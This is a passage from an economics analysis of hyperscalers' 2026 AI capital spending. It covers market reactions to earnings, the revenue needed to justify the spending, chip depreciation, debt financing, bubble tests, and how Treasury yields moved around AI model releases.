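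Alphabet's fall on 29 October shows even more clearly that spending was only part of the problem. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, called it the worst trading day in the company's history, and it erased about $500 billion of market value. That was more than twice Alphabet's entire capex plan for 2026, which was at most $205 billion, so investors must also have lowered their estimate of its other profits. Search revenue grew 12% when analysts had expected 15%, which fed fears that people were using AI instead of Google. If so, Alphabet was spending heavily on a technology that was hurting its main business.

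Cash had also become a problem. EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Slide Nearly 13% as Capital Spending Outpaces Cash Flow* (2026) reports that Alphabet's operations brought in $42.3 billion that quarter. This was about $9 billion less than it spent on capex. Amazon's free cash flow (cash from operations minus capex) had fallen from $14.8 billion to −$42.4 billion over the past year. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that Microsoft was the only one of the four that still had positive free cash flow in the third quarter.

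Microsoft was also the only company in the October group whose shares rose. Its cloud business was growing quickly, it was generating cash and it had spent less than analysts predicted because outside suppliers were late in delivering data-centre capacity. It is impossible to tell from one case which of these investors were rewarding. If it was the lower spending, they welcomed a delay in building data centres even though Microsoft's chief financial officer said that demand still exceeded supply.

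Meta's case is harder to fit with the idea that investors will accept any amount of spending from a growing company. Moadel (2026) described a "blowout quarter" in *Meta Falls 3% as Higher AI Spending Outlook Overshadows Earnings Beat*, but the shares still fell. Similar news had pushed them up in January 2025. Investors may have reacted differently because Meta's maximum planned spending had risen from $65 billion for 2025 to $145 billion, though a 3% fall is too small to be strong evidence for any explanation.

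The selling spread on Friday 30 October. The Nasdaq fell 2.9% and the S&P 500 fell 1.8%, and Nasdaq 100 companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value. Quiroz-Gutierrez blames the fall partly on AI spending and partly on a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel.

### What the money buys

Most of what a hyperscaler builds has several uses, so doubling its capex does not necessarily show that it believes in scaling. Microsoft wrote that its $80 billion was for data centres to train AI models and to "deploy AI and cloud-based applications". Jassy said the vast majority of Amazon's $100 billion was for AI in AWS, its cloud business, but the total also covered warehouses and deliveries. Alphabet uses its data centres for research, search and cloud customers.

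Data centre chips are used for inference as well as training, so capital spending could keep rising for years after larger pretraining runs had stopped producing much better models. Investors who took the spending as evidence that bigger runs still worked would then be wrong. Uko reports a search for small sites, which fits demand for inference because developers can spread inference over many buildings much more easily than a giant training run.

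Even the largest campuses are ambiguous evidence in the scaling debate. Epoch AI projects that the New Mexico site will have as much computing power as 5.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2028. That is about 51 times the 100,000 chips that Jensen Huang said in November 2024 were the most any recent model had needed. If OpenAI used the whole site for one training run of the same length, prediction error would fall by about 18% under the 2020 scaling law.

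Investors would disagree about whether an 18% cut is worth $165 billion, but nobody has to decide on that basis, because OpenAI can divide the site among training, experiments and serving users, and change the proportions later. This flexibility makes the investment safer, but it also means that a decision to build is weak evidence of what the builder expects from pretraining.

Better evidence would be a breakdown of how many chip-hours each company uses for final training runs, experiments and inference. If the share going to final runs grew while total capital spending rose, that would show confidence in bigger runs.

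### Spending to keep up with rivals

Companies may also build because they are afraid not to. Pichai told analysts in July 2024 that investing too little was a much greater risk for Alphabet than investing too much. Goldman (2026) reported that Zuckerberg announced Meta's large spending increase for 2026 as the company was trying to catch up with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

A hypothetical example with two cloud companies shows how this can raise spending even when the spending adds nothing to the industry's profits. Each company earns $100 billion. New data centres cost $30 billion, and a company that builds them while its rival does not takes $40 billion of profit from the rival. If both build, neither gains customers. The table shows what the first company earns after paying for its data centres.

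| | Rival does not build | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Company does not build | $100 billion | $60 billion |
| Company builds | $110 billion | $70 billion |

Each company earns $10 billion more by building, whatever its rival does, so both build and each ends up with $70 billion instead of the $100 billion it would have had if neither had built. Managers can therefore serve their own shareholders by spending, even though an investor who owns both companies would prefer that neither spent. Many investors own all the hyperscalers through index funds.

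On 5 February 2026, just after Alphabet said it might double its spending, its shares fell only 0.5% while the Nasdaq lost 1.6%, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Skepticism Spurs Broad Selling*. Microsoft fell 5% and Amazon, which had not yet announced its own spending plan, fell 4.4%. Investors may have concluded that Alphabet's rivals would have to match its spending or lose customers. But ServiceNow and Salesforce, which sell business software, fell 7.6% and 4.8% that day on fears that AI would replace their products. Microsoft also sells a lot of software, so the rivalry with Alphabet probably explains only part of its fall.

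The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because new data centres can create business as well as move it between companies. Cloud revenue at both Alphabet and Microsoft was growing very fast in late 2026, which would be impossible if they were only taking customers from each other. Fear of falling behind may explain why companies build so early and on such a scale, but they also have real customers.

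### Computing power and better algorithms

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the leader of the 2020 work on scaling laws, wrote in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the recent growth in model capabilities had come from better algorithms rather than more computing power. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were the best available when they came out.

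DeepSeek's V3 gives a sense of how little that is next to the hyperscalers' budgets. Training takes about six operations per parameter in use for each token of text, so V3 needed about

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

A training run of 10²⁶ operations is about 30 times as large as V3's, which reportedly cost $5.6 million. At the same cost per operation, it would cost roughly $170 million, less than one four-thousandth of what the four hyperscalers planned to spend in 2026. Even a hundred such runs would account for only about 2% of that spending. Anthropic may pay more or less per operation than DeepSeek did, but the gap is too wide for this to matter much. Other developers may train larger models, and Kaplan's figures cover only Anthropic's, but most of the new data centres cannot be for final training runs of this size.

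If better methods matter more than bigger runs, another small company might do what DeepSeek did, and an investor could conclude, though Kaplan did not, that the hyperscalers had overbuilt. Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers have to run experiments to find better methods. DeepSeek probably used far more chip-hours learning how to train V3 than on the final run, which supports his point.

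Anthropic buys large amounts of computing power and had sold shares to the public two weeks earlier, so it had an interest in persuading investors that the spending was worthwhile. The argument still makes sense, because a company can believe that ever-larger pretraining runs have become a poor investment and still want every chip it can get to search for better methods and run its existing models.

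## What returns would justify the spending and the share prices?

The four largest hyperscalers planned to spend about $740 billion in 2026. To earn a 10% return, that one year of spending would have to bring in roughly $390 billion to $595 billion in extra revenue a year, depending on how long the chips stay useful. If the companies keep spending at that rate, the revenue they need will approach $2 trillion a year.

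Analysts can similarly work backwards from share prices to find the profit growth investors expect. Both calculations show what investors or managers would have to believe, but not whether they are right. Small changes in the assumptions also change the answers a great deal.

### From spending to revenue

A data centre is worth building if the cash it earns over its life, discounted to today, at least covers its cost. The annuity factor is today's value of receiving $1 a year for a fixed number of years. At a discount rate r over N years it is

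annuity factor = (1 − (1 + r)^(−N)) / r

The revenue that the owner needs each year is then

yearly revenue = capex / (annuity factor × cash margin)

If the cash margin (the share of revenue left after running costs such as electricity and staff) is 50%, earning a 10% return on the $740 billion over five years requires revenue of about $390 billion a year. This is 740 / (3.79 × 0.5), where 3.79 is the five-year annuity factor at 10%. If the assets last only three years, the factor falls to 2.49 and the revenue needed rises to about $595 billion a year.

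The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumptions | Revenue needed per year |
|---|---|
| Five-year life, 10% return, 50% cash margin | $390 billion |
| Three-year life | $595 billion |
| Six-year life | $340 billion |
| 15% return | $440 billion |
| 40% cash margin | $490 billion |
| 60% cash margin | $325 billion |

Asset life matters most, at least over the range that analysts dispute. Shortening it from five years to three adds about $205 billion a year, while raising the required return from 10% to 15% adds only about $50 billion. Each year that a finished data centre sits idle for lack of electricity or customers also adds 10% to the revenue it must earn later.

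The calculation overstates the requirement in two ways. It counts all the spending as AI spending, although the same four companies already spent about $150 billion in 2022 (Wachter and Wachter, 2026, *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*). Subtracting that amount lowers the $390 billion to about $310 billion. It also depreciates buildings as fast as chips. If 40% of the money went on buildings and power equipment that last 20 years, the requirement would be about $305 billion with chips that last five years and $425 billion with chips that last three.

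But these figures cover only one year's spending, and the companies will want a return on next year's as well. If they spent $740 billion every year on assets that last five years, they would eventually have five years' worth in use at once and would need about $1.95 trillion of revenue a year. With three-year assets they would need about $1.8 trillion, which is slightly lower only because the same budget would maintain far fewer data centres.

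### How long do AI chips keep their value?

Large cloud companies generally spread the cost of their servers over five or six years in their accounts. Research Affiliates' *When will AI be both powerful and profitable* puts the productive life of an AI chip closer to three. It argues that newer chips do the same work more cheaply and so drive down the rent an owner can charge for old ones, even though old chips rarely break. By its figures, the hourly rent for Nvidia's H100 fell from a peak near $8 in 2024 to below $3 in late 2025 and below $1 in early 2026. In its fourth year, a chip still earns more than it costs to run, so the owner keeps it on, but it no longer earns enough to cover depreciation and a return on the original investment.

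The 2024 peak came during a severe shortage, so the fall from it probably overstates how fast chips normally lose value. An owner who signed a long contract at the old price also keeps earning it as long as the customer can pay. Wachter and Wachter choose a middle figure of four years.

The formula assumes the same revenue in each year, so if rents fall every year, it understates the first-year revenue needed, even for chips that last five years. If the revenue from a given set of chips fell by 30% a year, the $740 billion would have to bring in about $660 billion in its first year to earn the same 10% over five years, which is more than in the three-year case.

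Lenders seem reluctant to rely on the value of chips without guarantees. *AI狂飙背后的“债务黑洞”* (许, September 2026), a Chinese financial news report, describes how Nvidia guarantees some smaller cloud companies a minimum income for six years so that banks will lend to them. Broadcom guaranteed $31 billion of a $35 billion debt package, as well as the resale value of the chips the debt paid for. The guaranteed notes paid 5.75% interest, while the unguaranteed ones paid 8.5%. Some of that gap exists because holders of the unguaranteed notes would also be repaid later if the borrower failed, but the chipmakers would not need to offer guarantees if lenders were confident that six-year-old chips would still earn money.

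### Published estimates

The best-known early estimate came from *AI's $600B Question*, published in June 2024 by David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. Cahn doubled Nvidia's expected data-centre revenue of $150 billion a year, because chips make up about half the cost of a data centre. He doubled the result again so that the companies using the chips could earn a 50% gross margin, which brought the revenue needed to $600 billion a year. He guessed, generously, that AI revenue might reach $100 billion, which left a gap of $500 billion.

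This method is crude because it ignores how long the chips last and the return investors require, but it is easy to update. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion. If data centres supplied 92% of that, the same share as earlier in the year, Cahn's method now gives about $1.7 trillion.

J.P. Morgan made a more formal estimate in November 2025, calculating that AI companies would need about $650 billion of revenue a year, indefinitely, to earn 10% on the industry's investment through 2030. The bank compared this with charging every iPhone user about $35 a month. The widely quoted $650 billion figure looks low, because a 10% return on roughly $5 trillion of investment is $500 billion a year, which leaves only $150 billion to run the data centres and replace their chips.

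Wachter and Wachter instead infer the AI sector's output from a model of investment, explained later in this section. They estimate that output at about $870 billion a year before the boom and $2.34 trillion after 2027, a rise of almost $1.5 trillion.

| Estimate | Date | Method | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia | June 2024 | Nvidia's data-centre revenue × 4 | $600 billion |
| J.P. Morgan | November 2025 | 10% return on investment through 2030 | $650 billion |
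| Wachter and Wachter | June 2026 | Extra output that would justify spending through 2027 | $1.5 trillion |
| Sequoia's method, updated | November 2026 | Nvidia's data-centre revenue × 4 | $1.7 trillion |
| Annuity formula | Late 2026 plans | $740 billion spent every year, 10% return | $1.8–1.95 trillion |

The last three figures are closer than one would expect from such different methods, but they aren't independent, because all three start from the same companies' spending. Wachter and Wachter measure output rather than revenue.

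### What does AI actually earn?

Nobody can simply look up the industry's total AI revenue to compare with these estimates. Wang and Chen note that listed companies often report AI sales together with other cloud or software sales. Meta earns money from AI mostly by selling more advertising, which it does not record as AI revenue. Adding up the companies' figures would also count some money several times. A subscriber pays OpenAI, OpenAI pays Oracle for computing power, and Oracle pays Nvidia for chips, but only the subscriber's payment brings new money into the industry.

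Alphabet's results allow a rough check. Its quarterly cloud revenue was $15.2 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and grew 103% over the following year, which adds about $63 billion a year at the latest quarterly rate. By the annuity formula, Alphabet needs about $48 billion of extra revenue a year for five years to justify its 2025 capex of $91 billion. On these assumptions, cloud growth alone was enough to justify that spending. The spending planned for 2026, up to $205 billion, would require as much as another $108 billion a year.

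This is encouraging for Alphabet, but some of its cloud customers' money comes from investors in AI, including Alphabet itself. For example, Alphabet owns part of Anthropic and rents computing power to it. The European Central Bank warned in November 2026 that such deals inflate expected revenue because a company's own financing partly drives the demand it reports (Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*). Alphabet and Amazon also report higher profits when their stakes in Anthropic rise in value, although those gains don't come from customers.

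Falling prices make future revenue harder to predict. 许 reports that the price per token of the leading models fell by more than half from its peak in June to September 2026. After such a fall, developers must sell more than twice as many tokens to keep the same revenue. Customers may well buy far more than that, but this depends on the price elasticity of demand, which was also the unknown in the arguments over DeepSeek.

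### The growth in a share price

An analyst can start with a share price and solve for the growth that would justify it. Nvidia on 20 November 2024 is a useful example because two years of results have since come in. The company was worth about $3.6 trillion and had just reported a quarterly profit of $19.3 billion, or about $77 billion a year. Investors were paying about 47 times that annualized profit.

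The Gordon formula gives a poor answer here. At a 10% discount rate, it implies that profit would grow by almost 8% a year forever, and no company can outgrow the whole economy indefinitely. A more sensible model lets profit grow quickly for ten years and then by 4% a year:

value = E × [x + x² + … + x¹⁰ + x¹⁰ × 1.04 / (0.10 − 0.04)]

where E is current yearly profit, h is the growth rate for the first ten years and x = (1 + h) / 1.10. The last term is the value of all profits after year ten. For simplicity, the formula assumes that Nvidia pays out all its profit.

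A value of $3.6 trillion requires profit growth (h) of about 17% a year, which would bring Nvidia's annual profit to about $370 billion by late 2034. Investors who accepted a 9% return needed growth of only about 14%, while those who wanted 12% needed about 22%. The share price alone cannot show which return investors required.

Nvidia then grew much faster than any of these rates. At its 2024 profit margin of 55%, its quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in November 2026 would produce about $255 billion of profit a year, more than two-thirds of what it needed to earn by 2034 to justify the 2024 price. Nvidia therefore grew faster over the first two years than investors needed, but justifying that price also requires it to keep those profits for decades. If rivals or cautious customers later cut its profit in half, the early growth could still prove a poor guide to its long-term earnings.

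By the same formula, if profit grew 4% a year from the newer figure of $255 billion, Nvidia would be worth about $4.4 trillion at a 10% discount rate. An investor who pays more than that is counting on faster growth or accepting a lower return.

### What AI investment implies about economic growth

Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School, and Jonathan Wachter, who works at the hedge fund Point72, ask how productive AI must be for the hyperscalers' investment to make sense. They assume companies keep investing until the last dollar invested earns just enough to cover its costs. In their model, investors require a 15% annual return on AI capital and chips lose a quarter of their value each year, so the last dollar must bring in 40 cents a year.

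In the model, output in the AI sector is

Y = z^(2/3) × K^(1/3)

where K is the amount of capital and z is productivity, which covers everything else that makes the capital useful. If z doubles, the best amount of capital also doubles. A surge in investment therefore reveals how much more productive the companies think AI has become.

The five companies in the study are the four hyperscalers and Oracle. In 2022 they spent $155 billion, which the study treats as just enough to replace worn-out equipment. At a depreciation rate of 25%, their capital stock was then 155 / 0.25, or $620 billion. They had spent or were expected to spend $2,452 billion from 2024 through 2027. Some of this replaces old equipment, and the rest raises the capital stock to its new best level. Solving for the productivity increase gives

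(2,452 / 620 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.7

The spending makes sense if AI-sector productivity has risen to about 2.7 times its old level. With no further progress, that gain would make the US economy about 5% larger by 2030 than it would otherwise be. For comparison, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise overall productivity by only about 0.7% over ten years.

The study then includes a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of the years 2029 and 2030.

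| Further jumps | Probability | Extra economic growth by 2030 | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

The probability-weighted average is about 26%, but most of that comes from an assumption rather than from investment data. Wachter and Wachter chose 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty about whether a jump will happen. They support the choice with the wide spread of forecasts from AI researchers and the industry, but we can't tell from the companies' spending whether the right figure is 50% or 10%. Only the first jump, and the 5% growth that follows from it, comes from the spending.

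Even the first jump depends on spending that has not happened. The study's figure for 2027, $1,090 billion, makes up 44% of the four-year total, and none of the companies had given an official forecast for that year. Applying the same method to 2024–2026 alone gives a productivity increase of about 2.0 times instead of 2.7.

For the years after 2030, the study bases its estimate on share prices. In May 2026 the S&P 500 traded at about 94 times its yearly dividends, a yield of 1.06%. Investors who require a return of about 8% a year after inflation must therefore expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year. The study attributes all this growth to AI and infers that the chance of a new productivity jump is about 4% a year. The 7% figure probably overstates the growth of the companies themselves, because they also buy back shares, which raises the dividend on each remaining share even if total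 dividends don't grow.

Wachter and Wachter say their method measures what managers believe. Managers could all be too optimistic, as telecoms companies were when they laid too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. Each company might also be investing as if it will win most of the market, which they cannot all do. To test this, the study repeats the calculation for each company as if it were building only for itself. The implied productivity increase ranges from 2.0 times at Amazon to 6.1 times at Oracle, so every company seems to expect a large improvement even on its own. A costly race is still possible, because a company that expects to take customers from its rivals would also appear to expect high productivity.

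Companies could also invest less than the technology justifies if their managers are cautious or want to keep prices high by limiting supply.

### Do AI shares include an insurance premium?

Investors might pay a high price for AI shares without expecting especially high profits on average. Someone who fears losing their income to AI could buy the shares as a kind of insurance, because they should do well if that happens. They would then accept a poor average return, as people do with other insurance.

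Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, models this idea. Each year there is a small chance of an AI "singularity", which raises the economy's total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household's consumption falls by 25%. Dividends from AI companies more than triple, while those from other companies rise by 20%. The household wants to insure itself fully, but it can't buy the founders' stakes and private shares that receive much of the gain, so it bids up the AI shares it can buy.

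| Chance of a singularity per year | AI shares: price / dividend | Other shares: price / dividend |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 |

At a 1% chance of a singularity, AI shares cost twice as much per dollar of dividends as other shares, because they serve as insurance against it. The gap narrows if a singularity might also kill everyone, since investors who die can't use the payout.

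If half of Nvidia's $3.6 trillion value in November 2024 had been such an insurance premium, profit would have had to grow by about 8% a year for ten years to justify the other half, instead of 17% a year to justify the full value.

The model's numbers are illustrative and don't estimate the actual size of the premium. Its price-dividend ratios are far below the S&P 500's actual ratio of about 94, so only the comparison between the two kinds of share is informative. AI agents wrote most of the paper from Chen's outline, and Chen warns in a preface that their economic writing still falls short of what leading journals expect.

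Wachter and Wachter reach the opposite conclusion about risk. In their model, the typical investor gets richer when AI advances, so AI shares pay most when investors least need the money. Investors therefore demand a higher return for holding shares, about 3 percentage points higher once AI dominates the economy. The two models differ on who receives the gains from AI. Current prices may require more growth than the ordinary calculation gives if most shareholders expect to share in those gains, and less if most expect to lose out. A survey that asked investors whether they buy AI shares partly to protect themselves against losing their jobs would help decide between the models.

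### The next dollar and the next model

High profits from existing data centres do not show that new ones are worth building. Suppose a company's first $100 billion of data centres earns 20% a year and its next $100 billion earns 4%. The average return is 12%, which would satisfy an investor who wants 10%, but the second $100 billion was a mistake. Early customers often have the most valuable uses for AI, so returns could easily decline in this way.

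In Wachter and Wachter's model, the average dollar of AI capital produces three times as much output as the last dollar. But they assume that managers have correctly judged the return on that last dollar. To check this, an investor would need to know how much each new data centre adds to a company's profit, which companies don't publish.

The return on a new data centre should also be measured against what revenue would have been without it, not against last year's revenue. If the data centre keeps a $10 billion customer from moving to a rival, the retained revenue is a return on the spending even though total revenue doesn't rise.

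The investment could also be profitable even if larger models do not keep getting better. Wachter and Wachter's productivity figure can rise because of better algorithms, new uses for existing models or anything else that makes a chip more valuable. In their model, the jump that explains all the spending through 2027 happened before 2024, and companies are still building enough data centres to take advantage of it. Taken literally, the model implies that more than $2.4 trillion of spending could be worthwhile even if AI stopped improving today.

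### Can statistical tests find a bubble?

Economists usually define a bubble as the part of a price that expected future cash cannot justify. Wang and Chen review several ways of looking for one in AI shares, propose a research design, and weigh existing evidence, but they do not run any tests or produce new estimates.

One of the methods looks for explosive prices. In its simplest form, the researcher fits

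change in price = α + β × previous price

If β is positive, the price tends to rise by more the higher it already is, as it would if people were buying only because they expected to resell at a higher price. More advanced versions repeat the test over many periods to find when the explosive growth began and ended. But profits can also grow explosively. Nvidia's revenue more than doubled in the year to November 2026, and a share price that only kept pace with it could look like a bubble.

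Wang and Chen therefore suggest testing the gap between the price and an estimate of what the share is worth:

gap = log(price) − log(estimated value)

The difficulty is then in estimating what the shares are worth. Damodaran and Morningstar disagreed so widely about Nvidia in early 2025 that a researcher using one valuation would have found a large gap between price and value, while a researcher using the other would have found none. Tracking the gap over time with the same valuation method could still be useful, since a gap that keeps widening is more worrying than one that stays the same.

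Wang and Chen cite a 2019 study by Greenwood and colleagues, which found that an industry whose shares have risen sharply is more likely to crash afterwards, but that its average return is not necessarily low. Investors who avoid every boom would avoid the crashes but also miss the gains in industries whose shares keep rising.

As of May 2026, Wang and Chen judged AI to be a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They think the danger is greatest among private AI developers with very high valuations, software companies with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects. The leading chipmakers have more support from actual sales. This seems reasonable, although the parts of the industry depend on each other. If overvalued AI developers can no longer raise money, they will buy fewer chips, and the chipmakers' sales will fall.

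A bubble could help bring about the growth that investors expect. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) describes an economy that could settle at either a low or a high level of capital. Temporary optimism raises share prices, which encourages companies to build. If the optimism lasts until they have built enough, the economy can stay at the high level after prices fall. If it ends too early, the economy returns to the low level. A later fall in share prices would show that investors had paid too much, but not that the data centres were wasted.

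### Paying with borrowed money

The required-revenue calculation assumes that shareholders can absorb the loss if returns disappoint. That assumption is less safe when companies borrow to build. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, warned that AI companies' share prices depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations" while their debts are growing.

Croucher reports that the ECB found negative free cash flow at most US hyperscalers in 2026 and cited forecasts of about $5.5 trillion in cumulative capital spending by 2030. If all the assets this bought were in use at once, lasted five years and earned a 50% cash margin, the companies would need about $2.9 trillion of revenue a year to earn a 10% annual return. EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible* (2026) gives a higher forecast from the rating agency S&P, which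 expects six companies to spend more than $7 trillion from 2025 through 2030.

The companies' existing businesses will pay for most of the spending. 许 cites a Bank of America forecast that eight companies, including the hyperscalers and Oracle, will earn $3.3 trillion in operating cash from 2026 through 2028 and spend $3.7 trillion on capital projects. They would need another $400 billion from elsewhere, even before paying dividends or buying back shares. The bank puts the total need for outside finance by 2030 at $1.2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. Borrowing is attractive because it costs hyperscalers about 5% a year after tax, compared with more than 11% for money raised by selling shares.

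Borrowing makes a data centre riskier for its owner. A hypothetical data centre that costs $10 billion and lasts five years must earn $2.64 billion of cash a year to return 10%. If the owner borrows $8 billion of the cost at 6.5%, it must pay lenders about $1.93 billion a year. If the data centre then earns 25% less cash than planned, the owner keeps only about $50 million a year on a $2 billion investment. If it earns 30% less, it can't cover the debt payments, whereas an owner who hadn't borrowed would have made a bad investment but wouldn't default.

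Much of the borrowing stays off the hyperscalers' balance sheets because other companies build the data centres and rent them out. Lichtenberg reports that the ECB counted more than $4 trillion of such commitments in mid-2026 at eight companies, including Nvidia, Broadcom and Anthropic. A day earlier, the US Federal Reserve had counted more than $3 trillion at seven companies, using a different method. The investment firm Blue Owl Capital owns 80% of the joint venture for Meta's $27 billion Hyperion site in Louisiana, and the debt stays off Meta's balance sheet.

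These totals shouldn't be added to the required revenue as a separate cost, because they include rent and chip purchases for future years, some of which will appear later as ordinary capex or running costs. They matter because they are hard to cancel. A hyperscaler that loses confidence in AI can cut next year's capex but must still pay the rent it has already promised.

The ECB sees parallels with both the dot-com bubble and the subprime mortgage crisis. According to Croucher, it also acknowledges that hyperscalers' earnings have so far broadly kept pace with expectations. Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels* describes a stress test suggesting that the situation is not a repeat of 2008–09. It argues that the hyperscalers' ordinary debts are manageable, but that investors who hold technology shares, private loans and property debt may think they are diversified when all of these depend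 on future demand for AI.

Slok (2026) is more optimistic because pension funds and insurers are supplying much of the money. They can wait many years to be repaid, whereas bank depositors can demand their money overnight. Slok considers a pension fund a good match for a data centre with a useful life of 20 years. That may be true of the building, but the owner will have to replace the chips several times in that period.

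## What do bond yields say about investors' expectations of AI?

Long-term US government bond yields have tended to fall slightly around the release of leading AI models. This suggests that investors expect AI to affect the whole economy, but economists disagree about whether the falls reflect optimism or pessimism about growth. The falls are also weak evidence about scaling, because a new model can be better for many reasons besides the computing power that went into it.

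### Why look at government bonds?

A government bond pays the same fixed sum whichever companies win, unlike a chipmaker's share, which is a claim on profits from AI. Suppose a US Treasury bond will pay $100 in ten years. Investors who pay $82.03 for it today earn a yield of 2% a year, and those who pay $82.84 earn 1.9%. A 10-basis-point fall in the yield therefore means that the price has risen by about 1%.

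AI doesn't change the $100 the bond pays, so news about AI can move the bond's price only by changing how much investors value money in ten years' time, or how much they trust the government to pay them in money that keeps its value. Economists also look at Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), whose payments rise with consumer prices, so their yield is a fairly direct measure of the real interest rate, the rate after inflation.

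Share prices are a poor guide to growth expectations, even when profits are not in doubt. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) point out in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that faster growth raises companies' future profits but also raises the discount rate, and either effect could be larger.

### The interest-rate formula

In the standard model, the real interest rate is approximately

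r = ρ + γg + δ − ½γ²σ²

Here ρ is impatience, the rate at which people discount the future only because it is later, and g is the expected yearly growth in consumption per person. The parameter γ is risk aversion, which in this model also measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. The last two terms are δ, the yearly risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone, and σ², the variance of growth, which measures uncertainty.

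People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them a higher interest rate. The same is true of people who doubt they will live to spend their savings. Uncertainty lowers rates, because people save more in case things go badly.

The table uses an impatience of 1% and a risk aversion of 1. The first two rows are Chow and colleagues' own examples.

| What investors believe | Expected growth | Yearly risk of extinction | Standard deviation of growth | Real rate |
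|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 1% | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| Explosive growth | 30% | 0 | 0 | 31% |
| Ordinary growth with a risk of extinction | 1% | 5% | 0 | 7% |
| Faster but very uncertain growth | 3% | 0 | 20% | 2% |

Chow and colleagues conclude that long-term real rates should be high if investors expected transformative AI (technology as important as the industrial revolution). This holds whether investors expect AI to make everyone rich or to kill everyone, so a high rate would not show which outcome they expected. If people instead expect to survive a smaller disaster but be poorer, they save for it and rates fall.

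*AGI and the EMH* (2023), an earlier essay by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, applied this argument to real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans, which were low. Either investors thought transformative AI was unlikely in that period, or the market was badly wrong. *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), a Mercatus Center interview, covered why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not yet showing up in interest rates.

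Low interest rates are better evidence against investors being nearly certain of AI-driven abundance or extinction than against their seeing a modest chance of it. If investors saw a 10% chance that either outcome would make a 30-year bond's payment worthless to them by the time it came due, the bond would lose about 10% of its value. Spread over 30 years, that loss would raise the yield by only about 0.35 percentage points, which would be easy to miss among everything else that moves long-term rates. A 50% chance would add about 2.3 points.

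The link between growth and real rates is also less certain than the formula implies. Using data from dozens of countries, Chow and colleagues found that real rates were higher when professional forecasters expected faster growth, but other researchers have found a weak or even negative relationship. In theory, the link could also fail if people mostly care about consuming more than their neighbours, because growth that enriches everyone equally would give them no reason to save less. The same is true if AI leads to new products that keep extra money as valuable as before.

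### Yields around 30 model releases

Interest rates depend on many things besides AI, so Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, substantially revised in July 2026) uses an event study to examine changes around major model releases. It covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released such a model. From 30 trading days before a release to 30 trading days after it, Treasury yields fell by an average of more than 10 basis points at some maturities. TIPS yields also fell. Nvidia's shares and the S&P 500 showed no clear response.

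Yields began falling 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Leaks could explain some of this early fall, since developers often let outsiders test a model early. The evaluation organisation METR, for example, had a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before the public did. But the early fall could also have an unrelated cause.

To separate the releases that impressed people from those that disappointed them, Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. On one question, volunteers forecast when a single AI system will first pass a demanding Turing test, control a robot in general tasks and do well on several tests of knowledge. The median forecast moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of 13. The falls in yields were concentrated around the first group, and yields showed no statistically significant change around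 the second.

Yields fell after good news about AI progress but, oddly, did not rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news wasn't really bad. On another Metaculus question, about whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the average probability rose by 1.3 percentage points around the 17 good-news releases and by 0.5 points around the 13 bad-news ones. But most of the increase came in 2022 and 2023, because forecasters were already more than 95% sure by the autumn of 2023.

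### Could the falls be due to chance?

Thirty arbitrary dates might also show an average fall in yields. Andrews and Farboodi used three tests to see how likely this was:

- **Random dates.** They drew 5,000 sets of random dates, keeping the number in each year the same, and checked how often those dates produced a change as extreme as the real one. This test assumes that developers' release dates within a year are effectively random.
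- **Shifted yields.** They kept the release dates but moved the whole history of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. This allows for releases that come in clusters, as when one developer hurries out a model because a rival has just released one. But it requires data from long after each release, so they had to leave out those after 7 July 2025.
- **Matching ranks.** They ranked the releases by how far the Metaculus forecast moved and by how far yields moved, then checked whether the two rankings agreed more than they would by chance.

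The table gives the p-values, which show how often chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme. Andrews and Farboodi adjusted them for testing many maturities at once. Researchers usually treat a p-value below 0.05 as significant.

| Test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|
| Random dates, all releases | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| Random dates, 17 releases with earlier forecasts | 0.007 | 0.040 |
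| Shifted yields, all releases | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Shifted yields, 17 releases with earlier forecasts | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Matching ranks | 0.003 | 0.441 |

The evidence is fairly strong over the shorter window and weak over the longer one, partly because a longer window includes more unrelated news. The 2025 versions of the study already used the shorter window, so Andrews and Farboodi did not choose it to suit the newer data.

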